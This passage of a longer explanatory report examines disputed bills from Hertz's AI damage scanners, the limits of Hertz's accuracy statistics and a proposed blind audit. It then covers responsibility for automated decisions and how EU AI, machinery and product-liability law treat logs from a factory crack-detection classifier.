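If *d* is 90%, the chance is 9%. For a fainter dent that the scanner finds half the time, it is 25%. Keeping a list of every mark from earlier rentals would prevent most of these charges. *AI Rental Car Scans Produce Questionable Reports, Real Bills* (Stewart, 2026) mentions a report of a similar error at a competitor, Sixt, whose system mistook old scratches for new ones because the lighting differed between the pick-up and return lanes.

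### The $440 wheel

The best-documented bill is for a real mark. Ismail (2025), in *This Is What Happens When Hertz’s AI Scanner Finds Damage*, describes a renter named Patrick who returned a Volkswagen in Atlanta to Thrifty, a Hertz brand, with a one-inch scuff on a rear wheel. The bill arrived within minutes:

| Item | Amount | What Hertz says it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | $250 | The wheel |
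| Processing | $125 | "the cost to detect and estimate the damage" |
| Administration | $65 | Part of the cost of processing the claim |
| Total | $440 | |

Fees make up 43% of the total. The processing fee is hard to understand, because the scanner examines every car, damaged or not. Hertz didn't answer when Ismail asked whether fees are higher at locations with scanners.

Patrick could save $52 by paying within two days or $32.50 by paying within a week, which are exactly 80% and 50% of the $65 administrative fee. In two other cases, very quick payment would have saved the whole $65 fee. Hertz therefore seems to reduce only the administrative fee, and by more the sooner the customer pays.

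The discount can make it sensible to pay a wrong bill. Patrick would owe $388 if he paid within two days. If he disputed the $440 charge with a probability *p* of getting it cancelled, he would owe an average of $440 × (1 − *p*), so disputing would be cheaper only if *p* were above 12%. Another renter's bill fell from $195 to $130 if paid within a day, so *p* would have to be above 33%. With that discount, a renter who did nothing wrong but had a one-in-four chance of being believed would do better to pay, even before counting the time a dispute takes.

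Patrick wanted to ask about the charge first. The chatbot couldn't connect him to a person, though it could flag the claim for an agent to review later. He could also have phoned Thrifty's ordinary support line, but the site didn't make that clear, so he sent an email. A reply could take up to 10 days, and the discount ended after seven. He told Ismail he wouldn't take the discount, because "saving $30 to accept responsibility is not worth it".

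### Dents that renters couldn't find

Other renters dispute the damage itself. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, describes a Reddit user who went back to the car after getting a damage notice, saw no damage and recorded a video. Employees and managers blamed the scanner and told the renter to contact customer support, because they had no control over the claim.

Adam Foley's case is more informative because Hertz responded to it. The scanner found two small dents on his rental, one on the roof. Ismail's *Hertz AI Scanner Charges $350 for Tiny 'Dings' on Rental* (2025) gives the bill as $80 per dent plus $190 in fees, while Foley wrote that he owed $190. In the picture he posted, one dent looked smaller than a dime (about 0.7 inches across), which would put it below the one-inch standard.

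Hertz told The Autopian, in *Customers Are Outraged With Hertz AI Scanners*, that it had reviewed the case and that the new damage "was confirmed and documented as dents". This addresses whether the dents were real and new, but not whether they were large enough to charge for. Information Age reports that Hertz dropped the charge after seven weeks, about 20 automated messages and several news stories. That doesn't prove the scanner was wrong, since a company may drop a $190 claim to end the publicity.

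Hertz also told The Autopian that live agents review the pictures when a customer raises an issue in the chat, and that the "AI agent" then passes on the agents' decision. Renters may therefore have mistaken a person's decision for another automatic reply.

The scanners have advantages for renters, since a good scan at pick-up protects them from paying for the previous customer's dent. Disputes over rental damage are much older than AI, and the Los Angeles Times' *More for Your Money* (2011) advised people to take time-stamped photographs. Some of Ismail's readers thought the quick report and the pictures were fair. Foley called the idea "kind of compelling" but objected to charges for negligible marks and the lack of a person to talk to.

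### What "over 97%" leaves out

Hertz's main statistic comes from Mike Moore, an executive vice president, who said that "over 97% of vehicles scanned show no billable damage", as Newsmax (2025) reported. The remaining cars, up to 3%, are the ones that lead to charges. Suppose the scanners check 100,000 cars and Hertz bills for 3,000 of them. Each of these cases would fit Moore's statement:

| Case | Correct charges | Wrong charges | Cars with no charge |
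|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner nearly always right | 2,910 | 90 | 97,000 |
| Right half the time | 1,500 | 1,500 | 97,000 |
| Usually wrong | 300 | 2,700 | 97,000 |

The scanner's precision is 97% in the first case and 10% in the last. By Moore's figure, at most 3% of rentals can end in a wrong charge, but that could still mean up to 30,000 wrong charges for every million cars scanned.

UVeye's own figures don't help much either. It claims 96% accuracy without explaining how it calculated this, according to Carscoops' *This Michigan Dealer Group Will Scan Your Car For Free With AI* (2026). If that meant 4% of verdicts on whole cars were wrong, 100,000 scans would produce 4,000 errors, which could include all 3,000 charges or none of them.

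UVeye has reportedly advertised that its scanners detect five times as much damage as manual checks, with six times the total value. That would make the average finding worth 20% more than one from a manual check, which is surprising if the extra findings are mostly small marks that people overlook. The scanners may find expensive damage under the car, or the new system may price repairs higher. Neither figure shows how many of the extra findings are real.

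### Questions from Congress

On 20 August 2025, Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, wrote to Hertz about its damage scanners (House Oversight Committee, 2025). The subcommittee had an interest because federal employees rent cars for official business. Mace wrote that Hertz was apparently the only American rental company to send out damage assessments without human review, and that it was unclear how UVeye's system priced damage. She asked for a staff briefing within a week but didn't ask for accuracy figures.

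Blumenthal (2025), a Democratic senator, asked for much more. His letter of 26 August contains ten questions, with answers due by 16 September. They include:

- how accurate the scanners and Hertz's employees are, and how Hertz measures this
- how it calculates its fees, and why they are fair when they exceed the repair cost
- when a renter who appeals can reach a person
- how many claims renters appealed, and how many they settled within the discount period
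- how many claims involved damage that an employee's visual inspection hadn't found
- what minimum accuracy Hertz was willing to accept when it chose UVeye

The number of appeals would be a poor measure of errors because the discount gives people a reason to pay incorrect bills. The question about visual inspections is the most useful for an auditor because Hertz may already have those records. One renter in Blumenthal's letter received the $195 bill after an employee had looked at the car and seen no damage.

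Hertz doesn't appear to have published any answers. A law firm began looking for affected renters in mid-2025, but no lawsuit over the scanners seems to have followed by late 2026. In April 2026 Jack Schlossberg, a congressional candidate in New York, called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate. The agency told The Dallas Express that it doesn't disclose whether investigations exist (*“Microscopic Damage” Or Microscopic Scam*, 2026), so its silence doesn't show whether it is investigating. California fined Hertz $1.55 million in November 2026, but over customers' privacy choices (Smalley, *California fines Hertz $1.5 million for breaking state data privacy law*, 2026).

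Hertz has announced modest changes. In April 2026 it told Fox News that it had increased communication, raised awareness at locations with scanners and strengthened customer support. It also said that it doesn't charge for damage invisible to the human eye. It did not announce that a person would now check each finding before the bill goes out.

Others in the industry also want a person to check the scanner's findings. Sixt says its employees review every finding first. After a panel discussion at the industry's trade show in May, the trade journalist Romjue (2026) concluded in *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* that rental companies should make the final decision themselves.

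### A blind audit

Hertz could find out how many of its charges are wrong by having people inspect a random sample of cars without telling them what the scanner found. An inspector who knows that the scanner flagged the roof will look harder at the roof and may see a dent that isn't there.

A computer would select 400 flagged and 400 unflagged cars as they came back to several airports over a month, before Hertz billed anyone or cleaned the cars. Two inspectors with no ties to Hertz or UVeye would examine each car separately, then wash it and look again, because some apparent dents may be dirt. They would then get the pick-up photographs without the software's markings. For each mark, they would record whether it was real, whether it was new and whether it met the billing standard. A third inspector would settle disagreements.

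The inspectors will miss some faint dents, but that matters less here than it would for a vial or a reactor weld, because Hertz says it doesn't charge for invisible damage. If two people search a clean car at close range and can't find a dent, Hertz shouldn't bill for it under its own policy. A bigger concern is that inspectors may report dents that aren't there, because half of the sample is flagged cars and people who see many defects may start to report too many, as they do with vials. Adding some cars whose condition is known would show how often the inspectors are wrong.

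Suppose they find that 40 of the 400 flagged cars had no billable new damage. The estimated share of wrong charges is 10%, and the true share probably lies between 7% and 13%. If the same share applied to the 3,000 charges in the earlier example, 300 renters would have received a wrong bill.

Suppose also that 4 of the 400 unflagged cars had new damage that the scanner should have caught. At that 1% rate, the scanner would have missed damage on 970 of the 97,000 cars without a charge, although the true figure could easily be less than half or more than twice that. With 2,700 correct charges, it would have caught 2,700 of 3,670 damaged cars, a sensitivity of 74%. Sensitivity matters to renters too, because a scanner that misses damage on return may miss the same damage at the next pick-up.

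The two samples must stay separate in the calculation, because flagged cars are half of the cars sampled but only 3% of the fleet. Weighting each sample's results by its share of the fleet gives an overall accuracy of 98.7%. Hertz could truthfully publish that figure while one in ten of its charges was wrong.

If each inspector spent 10 minutes per car, the work would take about 270 hours. That labor would be a small cost for a company that charged Patrick $125 to detect and estimate one scuff.

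### What one renter needs

An audit would reveal the error rate but wouldn't settle any particular bill. For that, a renter needs evidence about one mark on one car:

| Evidence | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The renter's own time-stamped video from pick-up and return, including the roof and wheels | Whether the mark was already there, or absent on return |
| Both scans in full, with the time, place and number plate | Whether the pictures show the same car in the right order |
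| The size of the mark and the company's billing standard | Whether the damage is billable |
| The name of the reviewer and the time of the review | Whether a person looked at the pictures |
| An itemised estimate and any repair invoice | Whether the price reflects a real repair |

Time stamps matter even if a person has reviewed the pictures. Supercar Blondie's *More rental car companies are joining Hertz in adopting AI damage scanners* describes two customers whom Sixt billed for damage it had logged before they left the lot. Sixt had mixed up the time stamps, and it dropped the charges when the renters pointed this out.

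A repair invoice may not exist. Carscoops asked Hertz whether it fixes the damage it charges for, and had not received an answer by August 2025. A reader commenting on Stewart's article says a card insurer refused to cover a $600 Hertz bill without a repair invoice. The reader says they then disputed the charge through the card company and won, and that Hertz responded with a lifetime ban.

AutoSlash (2025), a car rental booking site, recommends asking for a human review and the damage report, appealing in writing with photographs, and keeping a record of every call. The renter should also go back to see the car if possible, because the next customer may drive it away within hours. The model version and score, which an auditor would want, matter less here because a renter can win by showing that the dent is old, without knowing why the classifier labelled it new. The company may or may not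 be legally required to hand over its records.

A customer who disputes a charge also needs to make sure they reach the real company. In November 2026 Nate Murphy returned a Hertz car in Seattle through a scanner lane with no employee present. KIRO 7's *Rental car customer has warning for other drivers after payment mishap* (2026) reports that he saw a charge on his account, couldn't get through to Hertz and searched for phone numbers online. Someone then told him the car's dashboard and suspension were damaged and that he could pay $185 now or risk thousands later. He paid. Hertz's local manager later told him there was no damage and that the original charge was for an extra day. The person on the phone was apparently an impostor, so this isn't evidence of a scanner error, but Murphy believed the demand partly because he had read about the scanners.

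### Is there a responsibility gap?

When employees say they have no control over a charge, it can seem that nobody is responsible for it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made a general argument of this kind about machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict its future behaviour.
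3. They therefore can't be held morally responsible or liable for it.

He thought society wouldn't realistically give up such machines, and would have to face the gap.

The first premise is plausible for blame but much less so for money, because a company that takes $440 by mistake should return it even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake.

The second premise is true of a single photograph. Hertz can't know in advance that the classifier will label a particular reflection as a dent. But it can measure how often such mistakes happen, and if it knows a tenth of its findings are wrong, it can predict that billing for all of them will produce wrong bills. Matthias was also thinking of machines that keep learning, which are harder to test than a frozen model. Whether UVeye's model changes between updates isn't public, but regular audits would work in either case.

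Even if both premises held for the classifier, they wouldn't apply to the bill, which also depended on choices that were predictable and under Hertz's control. The classifier marks a place on a picture. Hertz chose the one-inch standard, the fees and the discount deadline, and it chose to review findings only after a customer objects. It could have had staff check them first, as Sixt does, and UVeye itself cautions that its findings should assist a qualified technician, not replace one.

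Besides control, Porter's thesis on harm from autonomous systems lists the capacity to act as a moral agent, a causal role and knowledge as conditions for responsibility. Hertz could have pleaded ignorance when the first complaints arrived. But by September 2025 it had letters from both houses of Congress, and if it still didn't know the scanners' error rate, that was because it hadn't measured the rate or hadn't asked UVeye for it.

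The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's view that the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Applied to a company, this view oddly implies that Hertz could reduce its responsibility by removing the employees who might have intervened. The natural answer is that a company remains responsible for deciding to remove them.

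Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many responsible parties instead of none. That view fits this case better. UVeye built the classifier, Hertz's managers approved the billing process, and a reviewer who confirms a dent without checking its size is responsible for that omission. The practical difficulty is that each of them can blame another.

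A few wrong charges may remain that are nobody's fault. Suppose Hertz had audited the scanner and had a person check every finding, but still charged a renter for a shadow that both had classified as damage. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but Hertz would owe the renter a refund.

### Who takes the blame in practice

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, which she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. The analyst who missed the warning about the burning bearing in Ohio was at risk of being blamed in this way, because the railroad's procedures would have let the train continue even if the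 analyst had seen the warning.

Hertz's counter staff deal most directly with angry customers, but they fit Elish's description only in part. Her operators appear to be in control, whereas the counter staff openly say they can't change the charge. The renter is in some ways a closer match. Ismail reports that renters must admit fault to get the discount, so a renter who pays quickly to avoid trouble leaves a record in which the scanner was right and the renter caused the damage. Elish wrote about operators, not customers, but the effect on the record is similar.

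Adding human reviewers could create a new crumple zone, with reviewers taking the blame for the scanner's mistakes. If Hertz gave them ten seconds per charge and expected them to approve nearly everything, the scanner would still make the decisions, but the reviewers' names would be on the mistaken charges. Reviewers need enough time to compare the full pictures, and the authority to cancel a charge before the renter sees it. Spending two minutes on each of 3,000 charges would take 100 hours, which Hertz could easily afford.

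## European law on logs and liability for a wrong inspection decision

Hertz can refund a wrong charge, but if an inspection system wrongly accepts a car part, someone may get hurt years later, after the companies involved have deleted most of the evidence.

Suppose a European company casts the brackets that hold car brakes in place. A supplier sells it an inspection station that turns each bracket in front of a camera, and a frozen classifier in the station scores the pictures for cracks. In March 2029 a cracked bracket scores 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50, and passes. A car maker fits the bracket and sells the car in June. In October 2032 the bracket breaks, the car crashes, and the driver is seriously injured.

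The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, and its Machinery Regulation has recording rules for software that keeps machines safe. The new Product Liability Directive determines which companies must compensate the driver. Probably none of these laws required anyone to keep the picture of this bracket, but a company that can't produce it may have a weaker case in court.

### Is the crack detector "high-risk"?

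The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, which include recruitment, border control and policing but not inspecting car parts. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the product safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that product must undergo a safety assessment by an outside body.

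*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed this test in July 2026. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A camera that grades the paint on the bracket is therefore outside the Act's high-risk rules. The crack detector can't use that exception, because its purpose is to keep dangerous brackets out of cars. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also count a false negative, here a missed crack, as a malfunction. The Commission wrote this draft before the Omnibus became law, and it notes that its guidelines aren't binding (European Commission,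 2026); only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The crack detector may fall outside the rules for a different reason. Under the draft, a safety component is part of the regulated product, or is meant to be. The classifier never leaves the factory, so it is hard to call it part of the car. The driver's lawyer could reply that the classifier is part of the inspection station, which is also a regulated product, and that a classifier failure endangers people even far from the station. The definition's wording allows this reading, but the station would also have to be a machine that needs an outside assessment, and most machines don't.

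Even if the lawyer won both points, the logging duties wouldn't apply directly. The Act's duties apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. For Section B products, they take effect only through the law for that sector. Vehicles were in Section B from the start, and the Omnibus moved machinery there too.

| System | Safety component? | Do the AI Act's logging duties apply directly? |
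|---|---|---|
| Factory camera that grades paint | No | No |
| Factory camera that looks for cracks in brackets | Arguably, as part of the inspection station | No |
| Camera that stops a robot when a person comes near | Yes | No, only through machinery law |
| Software in a car that detects brake wear | Yes | No, only through vehicle law |
| Software that controls a lift's doors | Yes, if its failure could injure someone | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |

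It seems odd that the Act requires logs for a lift door but not for the last check on a brake. One defence is that vehicle law and liability law already cover the finished brake, however the factory inspected it. This is a fair answer about compensation, but it doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why the classifier passed the bracket.

### What a high-risk system has to log

Suppose the supplier also sells the model to a lift manufacturer, which builds it into lifts to check their brakes for cracks. This version would probably be high-risk. The AI Act's record-keeping rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, would then require it to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log would have to help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how the system works after sale.

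Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For a system that inspects lift brakes, it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so people could dispute whether the log must include the picture. The appliedAI Institute has matched Article 12 to records that engineers already know how to make. It recommends logging individual predictions to help find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour, and numbering versions of data and training runs to trace a model back to its origins. On that reading, a log entry containing only "14:02, no crack" would fall short, because nobody could use it to find the picture that was misclassified.

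The lift manufacturer would normally be the "provider" and the building's operator the "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system professionally. Articles 19 and 26 require each to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Authorities can request the provider's logs. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a description of the model may still exist years after the logs have been deleted.

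Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose people with the competence, training and authority for this work. A person doesn't have to look at every picture. The operator could perhaps comply by having a technician review the alarms and take the lift out of service when necessary, although a missed crack would produce no alarm to review.

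These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where equally protective sector rules can replace some of the duties, possibly including logging.

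Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If the manufacturer lawfully sold just one lift with this brake monitor in July 2028, it could keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties. The exemption could cover a frozen model for years. If retraining would count as a significant change, the exemption could also give the manufacturer a reason not to fix a known weakness.

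### Machinery records

The official reason for moving machinery to Section B was that the AI Act overlapped with the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the change followed lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight and the provider's duty to keep logs. But the Omnibus doesn't include Article 26, which requires deployers to keep logs, among the rules to carry over. Unless the Commission closes this gap, a factory that uses an AI machine may have no equivalent duty, even though the logs will often be on its computers.

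The Machinery Regulation already has two recording rules of its own, in the part of Annex III on control systems:

- **Decisions:** if a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for one year after collection.
- **Software versions:** the machine must allow a log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after its sale. This log must be available for five years after the upload.

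The regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of machine safety equipment. The records serve only to show a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies, and the regulation gives an injured driver no right to see them.

The rule on decisions probably doesn't cover the crack detector. In machinery law, a safety function reduces a danger that the machine creates, for example by stopping the inspection station's moving arm when a worker reaches in. The crack detector instead protects drivers from cracked brackets. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a frozen model, which changed during training but no longer does. The factory might therefore have to keep a year's data about the system that stops the arm, but none about the brackets.

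### Who pays the driver

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. If the part maker sold a bracket on 1 December 2026 and a car containing it was sold in 2027, the bracket and the car could therefore fall under different rules.

The new directive expressly includes software among products. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud (Council of the European Union, 2024). Liability doesn't depend on fault, so the driver can be compensated even if the argument about a moral "responsibility gap" remains unresolved.

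The driver has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. This should be fairly easy for the bracket, and the driver may not need to mention the classifier at all. If a brake part breaks during ordinary driving, the court can treat this as an "obvious malfunction" and presume that the part was defective. It also presumes that the defect caused the damage when the damage is typical of that defect, such as a crash after a brake fails.

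Compensation covers the injuries and the financial losses that follow from them. It doesn't cover damage to the car, because the directive excludes damage to a product caused by its own defective component. The driver would have to claim for the car on another legal basis, such as the sales contract.

Three companies could be liable:

| Company | Why it might have to pay | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
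| Car maker | It is responsible for the whole car, including components it fitted | The crack probably formed after the sale |
| Part maker | It made the defective component | The crack probably formed after it sold the bracket, or the car maker's design or instructions caused the defect |
| Model supplier | It made the software, which may be a defective product in its own right | Missing one crack doesn't make a classifier defective |

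The part maker can still be liable even if its own camera could not show the crack. The law allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. This defence should fail if an ultrasonic test would have revealed the crack.

The case against the model supplier is the least certain. The classifier is not part of the bracket or the car, so the driver would have to show that the classifier itself was defective. The directive helps by telling courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, failed to do so. But a supplier that promised to detect 99% of cracks has also implied that it will miss one in a hundred. I think that is a good defence to a claim based on a single miss, unless tests showed that the model detected only 80%. Courts haven't yet had an opportunity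 to decide the point under the new directive.

If more than one company is liable, the driver can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose a court awards €500,000 and the driver collects it from the car maker. The car maker can't reduce the payment by blaming the part maker, but it can then try to recover the money from the other liable companies under national law. The part maker may also have a claim against its supplier under their contract. No contract between the companies can limit what they owe the driver.

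The classifier's records matter most in these later disputes:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Picture of this bracket | Whether a visible crack was there before the bracket left the factory |
| Score, threshold and model version | Whether the model or a setting let the bracket through |
| History of changes | Who changed the model or the threshold, and why |
| Test results and the supplier's warnings | Whether the model worked as promised and the factory used it properly |

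The cracked bracket scored 0.31. If a supervisor at the factory had raised the threshold from 0.30 to 0.50 to reduce false calls, the supplier could point out that the original setting would have caught the crack. If instead the supplier had installed an update that lowered the scores of cracked brackets, the part maker would have the stronger argument.

All this requires a way to match the picture to the bracket, such as a serial number on the casting. If the factory stamps only a batch number and there are 5,000 brackets in a batch, investigators may have 5,000 pictures and no reliable way to tell which one shows the bracket.

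### Getting the records, or doing without them

Once the driver presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must, at the driver's request, order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Mondaq's *Defective by design*, a legal commentary, calls this right to disclosure the directive's most significant innovation, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them. The court can require a company to compile a new document from its existing data and to present technical evidence in an understandable form. For example, a part maker might have to turn a database of scores and software versions into a readable history of one bracket.

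The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. Companies can also request evidence from the driver, such as the broken bracket, which may show how old the crack is. The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit, so if the driver sues only the car maker, national law determines whether anyone can demand the supplier's files.

A missing log doesn't automatically shift the burden of proof. The effect depends on why it is missing:

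| What happened | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The part maker has the record but doesn't disclose it as ordered | The court presumes that the bracket was defective |
| A safety law required a product to have a logging function, and it had none | The court presumes that this product was defective |
| No law required a log, and nobody kept one | No automatic presumption |
| A law required a log for six months, and the company deleted it afterwards | Probably no automatic presumption |

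The second row connects product safety law to liability. In the recitals, the Council of the European Union gives a missing logging function as an example of non-compliance that triggers a presumption of defect. A passenger hurt by a lift with an AI brake monitor might benefit from this presumption, but a driver suing the maker of a factory crack detector probably couldn't, because the law probably doesn't require that system to keep logs. Whether the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk can therefore affect a victim's chances in court.

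If the case against the supplier is excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of its technical complexity, the driver only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and state that a claimant shouldn't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics. Evidence of a 60% chance that the classifier was defective might fail in a country whose courts normally require a high degree of probability, but it could be enough under this rule. The directive gives no percentages.

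All these presumptions are rebuttable, meaning the company can still win by proving the opposite. The missing picture can make this harder for the company that failed to keep it. If the part maker argues that a bad repair cracked the bracket in 2031, it has to show that the bracket was probably sound when it left the factory. A clear picture from March 2029 might show this, but without one the part maker would have to rely on the broken metal and its general inspection statistics.

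The minimum periods for keeping logs are much too short for this kind of dispute. Suppose the six-month and one-year rules did apply to the crack detector, and the part maker sold the bracket in the month it was inspected:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2029 | The classifier passes the bracket |
| September 2029 | The AI Act's six-month minimum ends |
| March 2030 | The Machinery Regulation's one-year period for decision data ends |
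| October 2032 | The bracket breaks |
| October 2035 | The driver's three years to sue end, if the driver knew at once about the defect and whom to sue |
| March 2039 | The part maker's liability expires, ten years after it sold the bracket |
| June 2039 | The car maker's liability expires |

A factory that kept the picture for only the shortest of these periods would have deleted it more than three years before the crash. The safest practice is to keep the picture and the decision record for the full ten years, and longer if someone has sued by then.

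### The unfinished logging standard

A technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, could settle some of what the AI Act leaves open. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of requirements and a common information model for logging events in AI systems, to be used with a risk management system. A vote on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS.

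*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June. A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still open for comments. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the international standard with the year 2026 and the European version as a final draft. A factory could use the drafts to plan its logs now, but it can't yet rely on them to prove compliance with Article 12.

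Practice may be further behind than the standards. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, all of which showed some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or safety. Their code called on 20 specialised software libraries for these purposes in 5,733 places. Privacy accounted for 89.3% of the calls and fairness for 2.1%. Only 31 of 382 sampled discussions about problems with the software dealt with such principles.

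The projects tended to log performance figures and training settings, but usually not the results of explanation methods such as SHAP. A survey of practitioners supported the researchers' proposals for fuller logs, but only 22 people answered, or 0.8% of those invited.

Shared code on GitHub is weak evidence about factories, which may log more because their customers demand it. The study also measured records such as the model's average error during training, which the driver's lawyers couldn't use to show how the model judged one bracket in March 2029. The picture, the score and the threshold would be more useful.

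### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Industry has already had some success in objecting to the cost. The Omnibus describes the burden of complying with the AI Act as heavier than expected and simplifies the paperwork for smaller companies. Machine makers also reasonably complained that they had to satisfy two overlapping laws. But the cost of assessments and paperwork is a poor argument against keeping pictures, because keeping them costs little.

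Suppose the factory inspects two million brackets a year and takes three 5-megabyte pictures of each, producing 30 terabytes a year. If archive storage costs €5 per terabyte per month, keeping one year's pictures for ten years costs €18,000, or about 0.9 cents per bracket. Backups, security and staff might multiply that cost several times, but it would still be small compared with a €500,000 claim in which the pictures could serve as evidence.

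Trade secrets are a more serious concern for the model supplier, whose main assets may be its parameters and training data. The directive lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings or have sensitive passages removed. A court could also appoint a neutral expert to run the frozen model on the stored picture, so that neither the driver nor the supplier's competitors receive the parameter file. This should be enough when the dispute is about one decision. If the driver claims that the training data was poor, somebody outside the company will have to examine that data, and the supplier will have a stronger reason for concern.

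Pictures of brackets contain no personal data, so privacy is a weak objection to keeping them. Privacy matters more for records of which inspector overruled the machine and for video of workers near a robot. The factory can store staff numbers instead of names, keep the list that matches them separately, and delete video of workers much sooner than pictures of brackets. The AI Act's retention rules also allow for data protection law.

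Companies may also keep few records because they fear that a picture of an obvious crack would damage them in court, though they are less open about this reason. For the part maker, this fear is mostly misplaced. It is probably liable for a cracked bracket with or without the picture, and the picture could help it recover money from the supplier or show that the crack came later. The supplier has less to gain from keeping the picture, which might show that its model missed a crack anyone could see. The part maker should therefore keep the pictures on its own systems and have the right to get the old model rerun, with both written into the contract before it buys the station.
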